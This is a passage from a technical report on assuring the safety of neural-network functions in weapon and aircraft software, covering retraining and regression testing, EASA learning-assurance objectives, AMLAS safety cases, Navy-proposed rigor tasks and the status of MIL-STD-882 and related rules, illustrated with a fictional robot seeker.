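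Both had a large record of how the other participants behave, which weapon testers usually lack. Zhao, Lam and colleagues took their lane changes from recordings of ordinary drivers. The estimate in the seeker example depends directly on the figure of one in 10,000. If look-alikes in rain at dusk are ten times as common, the failure rate is ten times as high, and no amount of staged testing would reveal it. The example also assumes that the seeker never fails elsewhere. To show that the remaining encounters add less than one failure in a million, the testers would again need about 3 million of them.

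Reliability models built on operational profiles make this dependence explicit. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the possible inputs into small cells. It estimates how often the network will receive an input from each cell and how often it errs there, then multiplies the two and adds up the results. The method tests the network on inputs near each labeled picture as well as on the picture itself, so it gets more information from each label. For camera images, though, nearly all cells contain no examples, so the frequencies have to come from another model of what the camera is likely to see. The data used to build that model do not include an enemy's future behavior.

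### Retraining and task TP-18

Regression testing repeats earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. TP-17 requires the program to add test cases for this purpose, and TP-18 requires "100% regression testing" of every safety-significant function the developer has updated. The Guide extends the requirement to software already in service.

For ordinary code, "updated" covers only the functions a programmer has changed, so only those need retesting. Retraining can change every weight, so the whole network counts as the updated function, and TP-18 calls for running every test on it. The National Academies warn that small changes to training data or model parameters can have very large effects on a system's behavior. For example, adding 200 pictures of a new ambulance may alter how the network classifies trucks at dusk.

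TP-18 also requires the program to retest safety-significant software and other software at the same level of rigor if no partition separates them. A network that uses shared weights to identify targets and estimate their speed has no such partition, so retraining it for better speed estimates should trigger the full set of recognition tests.

Rerunning the old tests is necessary but doesn't establish the new version's failure rate, because the developer has probably seen the failures and trained against them. The new version can also fail on different encounters while its score stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each fail on 10 of 10,000 encounters, but only two of the failures are the same. The rate is still 0.1 percent, but the new version fails on eight encounters that the old one handled correctly. If those eight involve ambulances, the hazard has changed. The regression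 report should therefore list every answer that went from right to wrong.

Some evidence does carry over. The labels, the operational profile and the tests of the inference code stay valid if the sensor and the code haven't changed. So does the validation of simulated scenes against real ones, although the program has to repeat any comparison that used the old network's scores. Earlier failure rates carry over only in part, through the relation

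new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of encounters that only the new version gets wrong

To estimate the last term, the program can run both versions on fresh, unlabeled recordings. Where they agree, the new version can't have introduced an error, so people need to check only the disagreements. Suppose the old version has a demonstrated failure rate below 0.1 percent, and the two versions disagree on 300 of 30,000 fresh encounters. Reviewers find that the old version was right and the new one wrong in six of the 300. At 95 percent confidence, the new version introduces errors in fewer than 0.04 percent of encounters. Adding the two bounds puts its failure rate below 0.14 percent, with at least 90 percent confidence because each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

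This takes 300 judgments instead of thousands, and it works best when retraining changes little. If the developer replaces the network's whole design, or retrains it for a new theater with a different profile, the old rate is of little use and the program needs a new test. The bound also grows because each update adds another term. After five updates like this one, it would reach 0.3 percent, three times the original limit, even if each new version was better than the last.

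## Learning-assurance objectives

A failure rate, a proof and a checked dataset each give a review board part of what it needs to know about a network, but a weapon program still has to decide which evidence to require. Civil aviation regulators have been writing a general list of assurance objectives for this purpose. These objectives state what a developer must show and let the developer choose the method.

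A task specifies the work engineers must do, whereas an objective specifies the result they must show. For example, IP-7 requires engineers to walk through the code. The matching objective would be to show that the software performs its intended function and nothing else. Salay and colleagues recommended roughly this change, from tasks to objectives, for the road-vehicle standard. An objective still applies when the technology changes, but someone has to judge whether the developer's method was good enough.

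EASA published its objectives in March 2024, in the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning. For many of them, it lists "anticipated means of compliance", the methods it expects to accept. It calls the approach learning assurance, meaning planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements and copes with new inputs.

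Some objectives are really tasks. A developer could describe the network's architecture (LM-01) and document the result of training (LM-05) and still have a poor network.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests leading back up on the right. EASA's process has the shape of a W because developers in effect build a network twice, once by training it and once by converting it into software for the aircraft. Applied to the delivery robot's seeker, the steps would be:

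1. **Requirements.** The developer writes requirements for the network together with the code that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs. They include the operational design domain (ODD) and the quality of the data.
2. **Data management.** The developer collects, labels and prepares pictures of profiles and divides them into three sets. The training set adjusts the weights, the validation set helps to choose between versions, and the test set stays unused until verification.
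3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the developer fixes the type of network, the learning algorithm, the measure of error, the way of choosing the starting weights and the performance it expects.
4. **Training.** The developer trains the seeker, checks it on the validation set, and repeats this until the results are good enough.
5. **Verification of the trained model.** Engineers run the seeker on the test set. If it fails and the developer changes the data or settings, the test set may no longer be valid and the program may need a new one.
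6. **Conversion.** The developer freezes the weights, changes their format for the robot's processor and writes the inference code.
7. **Verification of the converted model.** Engineers repeat the tests on the converted seeker, explain any differences, and then test it with the real camera attached.
8. **Verification of verification.** Engineers check that the data covered the whole domain, that the test procedures and results were correct, and that every requirement had a test.

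The last step includes evaluating performance over "all pairs of ODD parameters". For the seeker, this could mean the 21 pairs of parameters or the 246 pairs of bins. A program would need to agree with its reviewers on which applies, though even 246 pairs is a modest number to evaluate.

Under objective IMP-05, developers write the inference code to existing aviation software rules, so EASA keeps code-level rigor where there is code to examine. It makes an exception for graphics processors, which many networks run on, because existing hardware guidance does not cover the complex ways their parallel operations interfere with one another.

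### Objectives beside weapon tasks

The table paraphrases some of EASA's objectives and the evidence it expects. The right-hand column is a judgment about which tasks in the Implementation Guide each objective might replace.

| Objective | Expected evidence | Weapon task |
|---|---|---|
| DA-03: define the network's ODD and trace it to the system's | Expert review of the parameters, their ranges and their dependence on each other | No counterpart |
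| DA-08: pass requirements that arise during development to the safety assessors | Record that the assessors received them | RP-6, in part |
| DM-02: make labels meet the data requirements | Check against written labeling rules | No counterpart |
| DM-06: separate training, validation and test data | Check that the test set shares no data point with the others | No counterpart, but it supports TP-10 |
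| DM-07: verify the data at each stage | Counts of examples in each part of the domain; a reproducible path back to the source | IP-8 and TP-12, in part |
| LM-03: qualify the training environment | Statement of what the program relies on the tools to do | No counterpart |
| LM-04 and LM-14: state and check a limit on how much worse the network does on new inputs | Statistical bound, checked on the test set | No counterpart |
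| LM-07 and LM-11: show that training is reproducible and stable | Analysis of the effects of changed data, labels or starting weights | No counterpart |
| LM-10: verify the trained network against its requirements | Tests, and an analysis showing that they cover every requirement | TP-10 and TP-12 |
| LM-12 and LM-13: show that the network tolerates noise and adverse conditions | Tests with sensor noise, edge cases, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial examples | TP-12, for abnormal inputs |
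| LM-16: confirm that verification is complete | Review of procedures, results and coverage of the ODD | TP-8, in part |
| IMP-05: develop the inference code under existing rules | Ordinary software records | Keep DP-11, DP-12, IP-7, IP-11 and TP-5 to TP-8 for this code |
| IMP-06: show that conversion has not harmed the network | Comparison with the trained network, probably with formal methods | No counterpart |

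The rows without a counterpart mostly concern errors that ordinary software doesn't have. Hand-written code doesn't depend on the order of training examples, so the Guide doesn't cover the stability of training. A weapon program would have to add these rows to its tailored table rather than replace existing rows with them.

The table also has no objective that requires examining the weights for functions nobody requested, as DP-12 and IP-7 do for code. EASA expects its final verification step, supported by its explainability objectives, to raise confidence that there are no such functions. But a coverage check can only include the conditions someone listed, and explanations have a poor record of revealing a cue that nobody suspected.

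Another objective, RU-03, requires the developer to analyze the unused functions of a purchased network and prepare to deactivate them. If the network classifies eight vehicles and the weapon needs only one of them, the weapon's code can discard the other seven scores. But the weights that produced those scores would remain in the file and probably also contribute to the score the weapon uses.

### The bound on new errors

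Objective LM-04 shows how an ambitious objective can shrink in practice. EASA wants a number for the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on its training data and its error in operation. One formula it gives is

gap < √[(d × ln(2n ÷ d) + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ n]

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The letter d stands for the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. A more flexible family has a higher d and can fit accidental patterns more easily.

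With 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound for a small family (d = 1,000) is 23 percentage points. A network that makes no errors in training could therefore still be wrong in almost a quarter of cases in use. Reducing the bound to one point would require about 124 million examples.

The bounds are looser for large networks. If SMIRK's pedestrian detector had a VC dimension equal to its 7.5 million weights, 75 million training pictures would still give a bound of 55 points. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it points developers to bounds from a large test set, which do not depend on the network's complexity. With such bounds, LM-04 adds little to ordinary statistical testing and has the same weakness when the mix of conditions changes.

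### Scaling with criticality

Aviation engineers give each piece of software a development assurance level from A, for the most critical functions, to D, for minor ones. For each objective, EASA's table specifies whether the developer at a given level must satisfy it with independence, must satisfy it, or may choose whether to. "With independence" generally means that someone other than the developer verifies the item. The Implementation Guide mainly adds tasks as the level rises, while EASA can also change who does the checking.

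The data requirements can also become stricter. EASA might accept some overlap between training and test data at low criticality, but it wants none for safety-related applications.

For supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, EASA will at first accept networks only at levels C and D. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data, it will accept only level D. EASA says it set these limits because there is still little experience with the guidance and because methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives do not yet exist.

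The seeker would be outside these limits. MIL-STD-882E classes a single death as catastrophic, whereas aviation usually reserves "catastrophic" for accidents that kill many people or destroy the aircraft. One passenger's death would normally fall one category lower, which leads to level B, and EASA excludes level B too. The 2024 guidance also covers only systems that assist people or act under their full oversight, and the seeker makes its final approach unsupervised, which puts it in EASA's Level 3B. A weapon program therefore can't cite the guidance as a precedent for approving an autonomous LOR-1 function.

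### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA's objectives are not yet binding. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. It defers generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular branches of aviation.

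EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper and took comments until August 12. The draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI and explores Level 3 systems, including ones that operate with nobody present. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the 2025 specifications as a proposal and mentioned no adopted rule.

The 2024 guidance rules out online learning, in which a network keeps training during use. That would exclude the delivery robot's network for speed and direction, no matter how harmless its function is, because the network receives updates in real time.

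The industry standard is a separate document, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), has been working on it since 2019. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which explains why existing methods did not fit. Its members say the new standard covers supervised learning that ends before the product enters service, which leaves out unsupervised, reinforcement and online learning.

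EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft of the standard in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month give a target publication date of June 2026, but its EUROCAE page lists the standard as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. A contract that cites ED-324 should specify the draft or final edition, because the requirements may differ.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is less detailed. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets a direction for future work rather than listing objectives to satisfy. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that adaptation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety case. The FAA does not rule out frequent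 updates to fixed networks, but Unmanned Airspace quotes its view that having to assure each update limits how often developers can make them.

### AMLAS and the written argument

The University of York's AMLAS method, which SMIRK's developers followed, uses much of the same evidence but justifies it differently. In each of its six stages, the developer completes a template for part of a safety argument.

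| AMLAS stage | What the developer argues |
|---|---|
| Safety assurance scoping | The network's safety requirements follow from the hazards of the whole system |
| Safety requirements | The limits on performance and robustness are enough to meet them |
| Data management | The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| Model learning | The type of network and the training method suit the requirements |
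| Model verification | Evidence independent of development shows that the network meets the requirements |
| Model deployment | The network still meets them inside the system, which tolerates its remaining errors |

The argument is a diagram of claims, with the reasons and evidence for each. For example, the evidence that the seeker accepts at most 0.1 percent of look-alikes in rain might be 3,000 staged encounters without a failure. The developer also has to explain why those encounters support the claim, for instance because they involved many different people, streets and rainstorms. A reviewer who learns that all 3,000 took place on one street can reject that explanation without disputing the test result.

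With EASA's list, a developer shows compliance objective by objective. EASA requires representative data, so a good reviewer might well find the same problem. But nobody has to write down why satisfying all the objectives would make this particular system safe enough, because the regulator has in effect made that judgment for every system in advance. This gives developers more certainty and makes programs easier to compare, while AMLAS is better suited to an unusual weapon with hazards that a general list does not cover.

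Written arguments can also have serious flaws. Fourteen people died when a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that work on the aircraft's safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. People who write an argument usually want it to succeed, and a fixed list at least prevents them from leaving out an inconvenient topic. A weapon program could therefore sensibly use EASA's objectives to check what an AMLAS argument includes.

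### Whether compliance reduces failures

Engineers have reviewed code and measured structural coverage for decades. Learning-assurance objectives are new, and there is hardly any evidence that networks that satisfy them fail less often than networks that don't. A review board that accepted them in place of the familiar code-level tasks would be relying mainly on the objectives seeming reasonable.

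Much of this is right, and EASA concedes it by limiting criticality. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes a pilots' group, the European Cockpit Association, which argues that labeling a system "AI" does not justify less control or understanding of it.

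Developers of critical aircraft software complete all the code-level tasks together, so a good safety record can't show how much any one task contributed. Researchers still disagree about whether structural coverage correlates with software quality. The tasks also offer little protection against bad requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software behaved broadly as specified when it received false data from a faulty sensor.

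The code-level tasks have a good record on code, but that record does not carry over to trained weights. The practical alternative to learning assurance is often to leave the function out. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that conventional engineering can't readily solve problems such as perception in poor visibility. A board may reasonably decide that a weapon should not have autonomous recognition, but the long use of code-level tasks is not a reason to approve a weapon that has it.

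Trial applications show that developers can produce the evidence. SMIRK's team completed all six AMLAS stages and published the full case. This let readers find its faults, such as the limit that differs between the specification and the results. EASA's guidance describes partial applications with Daedalean on a visual landing system and with Boeing on an automatic taxiing system. None of these trials compares networks built with and without the method, so they can't show that it reduces failures.

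A direct comparison would require many networks. If 20 percent of ordinary networks developed a serious fault in service and compliance cut this to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 networks in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and no weapon program will have 400 comparable networks.

A program could learn more by giving a team networks with seeded faults and recording which objectives led the team to each fault. An objective that never led to a fault would need a better means of compliance. EASA also has developers set target values and evaluation periods to check their design assumptions in service. For weapons, seekers on captive-carry flights and networks that only advise analysts could supply in-service data long before an autonomous weapon did.

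### Military adoption

It is unclear whether any military authority has formally adopted EASA's objectives or AMLAS for approving a weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence came close in November 2024, when it published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. This directive covers the governance, development and assurance of military AI throughout its life, including its safety. It is a department-wide policy, so a program still needs a technical method for showing that a particular network is acceptable.

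AMLAS is probably the easier method to fit into British practice. Defence Standard 00-056 already requires contractors to write safety cases, and an AMLAS argument can form the part that deals with the network. EASA's objectives would need more adaptation, starting with a way to convert British risk classes into aviation assurance levels.

In the rest of Europe, the European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defense in May 2025, but it does not bind national authorities. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and EASA has no general authority over military aircraft. EASA's rules could still affect military aircraft indirectly, because national authorities can choose to adopt the common European military airworthiness requirements, which closely follow EASA's civil ones. These requirements concern whether an aircraft is safe to fly, so an aircraft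 could meet all of them while carrying a missile whose seeker selects the wrong target.

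## Rigor tasks drafted for AI by US defense bodies

US safety engineers have also drafted rigor tasks for learned functions. The Navy has published the most detailed ones, first in the 2021 study that introduced the delivery robot and then in a set of fourteen tasks a year later. Both are proposals, and many of the tasks have engineers discuss a question but set no result that the network has to reach.

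### Scoring a function as an "AI type"

Nagy and Sivapragasam kept functional hazard analysis as the way to identify critical functions, because they found no gap in it. Their additions start once an engineer knows that a function is critical and that the developer may use machine learning for it. The engineer then gives the function one point for each criterion it meets:

1. The developer builds the algorithm from approximations, such as simulated data, instead of an equation that accurately represents the physics.
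2. The developer builds it from samples that are only part of what the function could encounter.

A function with one or two points is an "AI type" and needs the extra analysis. The seeker gets two points because most of its training images are synthetic and no collection could include every view of every passer-by. The switching function, which compares a distance with a set value, gets none.

The criteria also cover much ordinary software. Nagy later cited a program that uses an average speed instead of actual speeds and a decision tree based on experts' rules. A firing table fitted to range trials would probably score a point too. Including too much is safer than including too little, but a developer who wanted to avoid the work could claim that an equation represents the physics "accurately", and the definition doesn't specify how accurate it has to be.

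The hazard analysis gets three new columns for each AI-type function. The developer records the score and the algorithm in the first column. If the algorithm is a neural network with three or more layers, the developer also states whether there is enough training data and, if not, whether older methods such as logistic regression would work. The developer uses the second column to explain why ordinary code can't perform the function, and the third to explain why the function needs its level of autonomy.

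These questions are most useful early, while the program can still choose a simpler design. But any written answer is enough to complete a column. The study's slides, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021), compare training an AI with training a person and call for a stated likelihood of success in both cases. The autonomy column includes a question about the expected success rate when the design has no independent checks, but it sets no minimum.

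### Questions about interfaces and training data

The study also adds questions to the subsystem hazard analysis, which examines each part of the system in detail. Six of these questions concern corrupted data arriving through an interface. In the example below, the seeker's infrared channel fails and the interface delivers zeros instead of its data. The answers are invented.

| Question | Possible answer for the seeker |
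|---|---|
| Does this corruption call for more training? | Yes |
| Does the training data have to become more complex? | Yes, it needs pictures with color but no infrared |
| Will the developer consider these variations when choosing the algorithm? | Yes, by comparing candidates on color-only pictures |
| Does the amount of training data have to rise significantly? | Yes, by about a fifth |
| Will it be hard to create or find enough of this data? | No, the developer can blank out the infrared in existing pictures |
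| Will the added data represent the real fault? | Only partly, because a failing sensor may produce noise instead of zeros |

The last answer shows how the questions can help, since a developer who had only blanked out the infrared might not have thought about noise. But only the first question has a yes-or-no answer, and none of the six sets a limit on how often the seeker may choose the wrong person without infrared. They also focus on training the network to cope with the fault, although a few lines of ordinary code that stop this robot when the infrared fails would be much easier to verify.

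The remaining questions depend on how data reaches the algorithm. The data may come from several sources that each supply a few values, from one source that supplies many values together, or from a mixture. The seeker's camera is an example of a single source, while the mission planner, which chooses the robots' routes, uses several.

The study's worked example is a planner function with five classes and 17 named inputs, trained on 15,000 samples. An engineer can ask what happens when one of those inputs is missing, but that question is harder to apply to thousands of pixels that have no individual meaning.

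### Nagy's fourteen tasks

In 2022, Nagy presented fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI across five stages of development. The right-hand column is a judgment about what each task yields.

| Task | Stages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the function as an AI type | Requirements | Yes or no |
| 2. Justify the use of AI | Requirements | Discussion |
| 3. Justify the level of autonomy | Requirements | Discussion |
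| 4. Discuss best practices for AI development | Requirements, architecture, testing | Discussion |
| 5. Training Set Alignment Test (TSAT) | Requirements, architecture, code | Score out of 10 with no fixed pass mark |
| 6. Source to Attribute Ratios (StAR-n) | Requirements, architecture, code | Color that sets the amount of documentation |
| 7. Discuss best practices for creating data | Requirements, architecture, code | Discussion |
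| 8. k-fold variation, including reserved test data | Requirements, testing | Yes or no |
| 9. Missing and sparse data tables | Requirements, algorithm design, testing | Pass or fail against the program's own numbers |
| 10. Confusion matrix | Algorithm design, testing | Counts of right and wrong answers |
| 11. ROC or precision-recall analysis | Algorithm design, code, testing | Measure of how well the network separates classes |
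| 12. Bias, variance and the "sweet spot" | Algorithm design | Choice between a model that is too simple and one that is too closely fitted |
| 13. Subsystem hazard analysis | Algorithm design, code, testing | List of hazards |
| 14. Discuss best practices for algorithm development | Algorithm design, code, testing | Discussion |

Only task 9 has the program set limits in advance and compare measurements with them. Tasks 10 and 11 could also produce a pass or fail result if the program added limits to them. Five of the fourteen tasks are justifications or discussions.

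Nagy also offers five levels of confidence. The highest applies all fourteen tasks, for a total of 32 applications across the stages. The next drops the code stage, which leaves 26 applications, and the lower levels have 18, 14 and 4. The lowest consists of the first four tasks at the requirements stage, so a program could complete it without measuring anything. Green says the user chooses the level. A weapon program would instead have to tie it to the criticality index, presumably with the highest level at LOR-1.

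The six tasks at the code stage cover training data, performance curves, hazards and good practice. Judging by their titles and descriptions, none requires examining the weights for unrequested functions. The tasks could therefore fill gaps in Appendix A of the Implementation Guide, such as the missing row for training data, but they can't serve the whole purpose of IP-7.

### The Training Set Alignment Test

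For task 5, experts rank the features the network should learn, and engineers rank the same features by how often they occur in the training data. The TSAT score measures how closely the two rankings agree. In Nagy's example from the mission planner, the score is 8.3 out of 10. He considers a perfect match unrealistic and suggests that it might be reasonable to expect a score above 5, or even 7.5.

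For the seeker, the features could be parts of the recipient's profile. The table uses invented numbers, with 5 as the highest grade.

| Feature | Grade for importance | Share of training pictures that show it | Grade for frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 5 | 90% | 4 | 1 |
| Chin | 4 | 45% | 1 | 3 |
| Forehead | 3 | 95% | 5 | 2 |
| Ear | 2 | 60% | 2 | 0 |
| Hair | 1 | 85% | 3 | 2 |

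The differences add up to 8, and with five features they could add up to at most 12. A simple illustrative score is

10 × (1 − 8 ÷ 12) = 3.3

The low score helps the engineer find a real problem. Scarves or collars hide the chin in more than half of the pictures. If the developer replaces some of those pictures so that 92 percent of the set shows the chin and the other shares stay the same, the score rises only to 5.0, because the forehead still appears slightly more often than the nose. That difference hardly matters when both appear in at least 90 percent of pictures.

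A score based on ranks can also be too high. If every share in the table were a tenth as large, the score would not change, although the network would have far fewer examples to learn from. A program that adopted TSAT should therefore set a minimum share for each feature as well as a minimum score. Like any review of data, the test can't show which features the network uses.

### The color-coded ratios

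Task 6 divides features into primary ones, which the network should mainly depend on, and secondary or lower ones, which may help when the primary ones are unavailable. Nagy calculates two ratios for each class:

σ = number of primary features ÷ number of all features

δ = number of examples with primary features ÷ number of all examples

If the nose and chin are the seeker's primary features, σ is 2/5, or 0.4. If 8,000 of 20,000 pictures show both, δ is also 0.4. The engineer looks up this pair on a ten-by-ten grid that the program colored during the requirements stage.

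| Color | Evidence the program needs |
|---|---|
| Green | Records of the data, success rates and TSAT results |
| Yellow | The same, plus a justification that the network can handle the unexpected |
| Red | All of the above, plus an account of how someone or something will supervise the network when the unexpected happens |

A program can pass with any color rating by writing more. For the seeker, though, a red rating would be almost the same as failing, because nobody supervises the final approach and the program would have to change the design before it could give a truthful account. The task is therefore stricter for autonomous functions than it first appears.

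The weakness is that the program chooses the grid's colors, and Nagy says it can change them. A review board would have to approve the grid before anyone counted the pictures. Otherwise, the program could color the cell green after learning where the seeker fell.

### Missing and sparse data

For task 9, the program writes one set of tables with the values it requires and later fills in a matching set with the actual values. The tables cover the sources and features available for each class, how often each group of features occurs, the success rate with each group, and the balance between classes.

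Nagy distinguishes data that is missing because equipment failed from data that is sparse because there was nothing to collect. The seeker's data is missing if its infrared camera breaks, and sparse if the camera works but the recipient's scarf covers the chin. The following table shows invented success rates for the seeker.

| Features visible | Required success rate | Tolerance | Measured | Result |
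|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose and chin | 99% | 1 point | 98.6% | Accepted |
| Nose only | 97% | 1 point | 96.8% | Accepted |
| Neither | 90% | 1 point | 81.0% | Not accepted |

This is the closest of the fourteen tasks to an ordinary safety test, because a developer can't explain away the last row. But in the first row, the tolerance lets the error rate double from 1 to 2 percent. A program that wants a success rate of at least 99 percent should write that as a minimum and drop the tolerance.

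A success rate also counts missed recipients and accepted strangers together. If the first row comes from 1,000 encounters with the recipient and 1,000 with strangers, the seeker made 28 errors. It matters a great deal whether 2 or 26 of those errors were accepted strangers. The confusion matrix in task 10, which counts the network's answers for each true class, would show how many there were. For a catastrophic hazard, the program should set its limit on accepted strangers.

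Task 8 is to check whether the program has set aside test data before any developer uses it. Nagy suggests that when real data is scarce, testing should have priority and might use all of it. The seeker would then be trained only on synthetic pictures, which seems a sensible trade. Nagy also recommends selecting the test data at random, but the program should select whole events instead of single pictures.

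Nagy accepts that none of this prepares a network for unexpected inputs and says that a model's performance on such inputs cannot be predicted or trusted. The evidence for the tasks is also thin, because they come from work on one fictional system and the proposal includes no trial comparing networks built with and without them.

### The unfinished revision of MIL-STD-882

The standard itself is the most natural place for an official version of these tasks. According to Green, Air Force Materiel Command drafted a revision, MIL-STD-882F, in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on machine learning "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its AI criticality matrix, AI criticality index and AI level of rigor still needed work.

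AI may not need a separate index, since the Navy study found that the existing one also works for networks. An AI index could lead engineers to a different list of tasks, but adding an AI column to the existing task table would do the same. An AI index could also measure how much remains unknown about a network, which the existing index doesn't do, but a developer might then use a good score to argue for less testing of a function that could still kill someone.

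The Pentagon decided to set up a joint working group on the standard in February 2021, a month after the draft's date. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the group's first two years. It had to consider whether a non-government standard could replace MIL-STD-882E, because US law requires agencies to use such standards when practical. Of the 31 candidates it identified, the group found only SAE International's GEIA-STD-0010 worth a full evaluation. It rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because that standard has no mandatory risk matrix.

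The Defense Standardization Council then asked for more work on both options. The group was to ask standards bodies whether they could write or adapt a suitable standard, and to identify gaps in the existing one. Identifying the gaps was supposed to take two or three months from mid-2023. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega reported that review meetings on the gaps were still under way and that the request to standards bodies had not been sent. The Air Force would publish any revision in increments, first as 882F and then as 882G.

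Green's slides list possible additions as of August 2023, including an AI rigor task, an enhanced functional hazard analysis and a machine-learning handbook. According to Hales, none of these were in Change 1, the update on civilian harm that came out the following month.

The Department of Defense does not appear to have published MIL-STD-882F by October 2026. The Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated May 1, still cites MIL-STD-882E. A program therefore has no official AI criticality index and no AI task list in the standard, more than five years after the first draft.

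### Airworthiness and "complex functions"

In a two-page advisory, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), the Air Force dealt with the same problem in aircraft software by telling programs to expect exceptions. The advisory uses "complex functions" to mean software, including neural networks, that relies on learning or adaptive algorithms instead of pre-programmed behavior.

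According to the advisory, these functions typically do not meet all the software verification expectations in MIL-HDBK-516C, the military handbook of airworthiness criteria. Programs may need special architectures and their own standards and methods for showing compliance. The Air Force advises them to consult its airworthiness experts early, but leaves each program to work out which tests could replace the expectations a network can't meet.

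The Department of Defense's handbook *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* is only guidance, and it states that nobody can cite it as a requirement. But an Air Force program selects and tailors the handbook's criteria to form an aircraft's certification basis, and the Air Force's *Fundamentals of USAF Airworthiness Process* describes the criteria in that basis as required. The handbook's guidance can therefore become binding for a particular aircraft.

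Under the Air Force's *AWB-100A*, a bulletin on the airworthiness process, a compliance report lists the evidence for each criterion and the hazards and risks of any criterion the aircraft doesn't meet. The report should therefore record any software criterion that a network can't satisfy. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5030.61* (2024) sets airworthiness policy for the whole department.

A new edition of the handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, came out on May 29, 2026 (lesliehenry1, 2026, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*). It separates the checks an aircraft needs before flight testing from those that can come later. The 2022 advisory applies to all versions of the handbook, so a program using the new edition should still expect to tailor its criteria for a neural network.

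The Army has worked on a different approval, materiel release, which clears equipment for soldiers to use. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents work by the Aviation and Missile Command's safety office on adapting risk assessment for AI to support this process.

### Which documents bind a program

The January 2023 edition of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and realistic developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whatever rigor tasks a program chooses. The testing must consider adversaries who adapt, and a changed system must be retested to show that its safety features still work. The directive does not set a maximum failure rate or a number of trials.

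DoDM 5000.101, a December 2024 manual, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testers try a system in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. They may discover, for example, that a seeker fails at dusk, but by then the developer has usually chosen the data and design. It is unclear whether the Pentagon changed the manual or the directive during 2026.

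Developmental testing starts earlier, and the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) helps government teams plan it. The department presents this edition as the test community's current consensus and expects to update it.

| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Binding when a contract requires it |
| Implementation Guide | Advice until a contract or an approved safety plan adopts its tasks |
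| Nagy's fourteen tasks | Proposal, which a contract could make binding |
| MIL-HDBK-516 | Guidance until its criteria enter an aircraft's certification basis |
| Advisory on complex functions | Advice |
| Developmental testing guidebook | Advice |
| DoDM 5000.101 | Binding on the military departments and agencies for the testing it covers |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the military departments and agencies |

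The Department of Defense states in the scope of MIL-STD-882E that only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory if a contract cites the standard without naming any optional tasks. Section 4 contains the criticality index and the analyses it requires, so even the minimum work must include code analysis for the seeker.

Nagy would bind a developer through the contract data requirements list, which names the documents a contractor has to deliver. The program would add an AI Development Plan made up of five documents that cover the first nine tasks. This works without a new standard, but unless the program also sets numerical requirements, a contractor could fulfill the contract by delivering five documents that contain only discussion.

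### Tailoring or a recorded shortfall

A program that wants to use AI tasks today can write them into its tailored task table and seek approval. For the seeker, it might keep IP-7 for the inference code, add the missing and sparse data tables, and set a limit on accepted strangers. The main advantage is that the developer learns what evidence the review authorities expect before collecting the data, when changes are still easy to make.

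The approvers, however, have no official AI task list to compare the proposal with. Two boards could accept quite different evidence for similar seekers, and a program under schedule pressure has a reason to propose tasks it knows it can complete. Tailoring could also remove the automatic "high" rating for incomplete work, even though nobody has been able to review the weights.

Even with the table approved, the program would still have to either persuade the authorities that the new tasks count as the code analysis the standard requires at index 1, or obtain formal approval to change that requirement.

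The alternative is to leave the code-level work on the weights incomplete and ask the responsible official to accept a high risk. This needs no new method and keeps the gap visible. The decision also goes to someone senior enough to refuse, after the users' representative has formally concurred.

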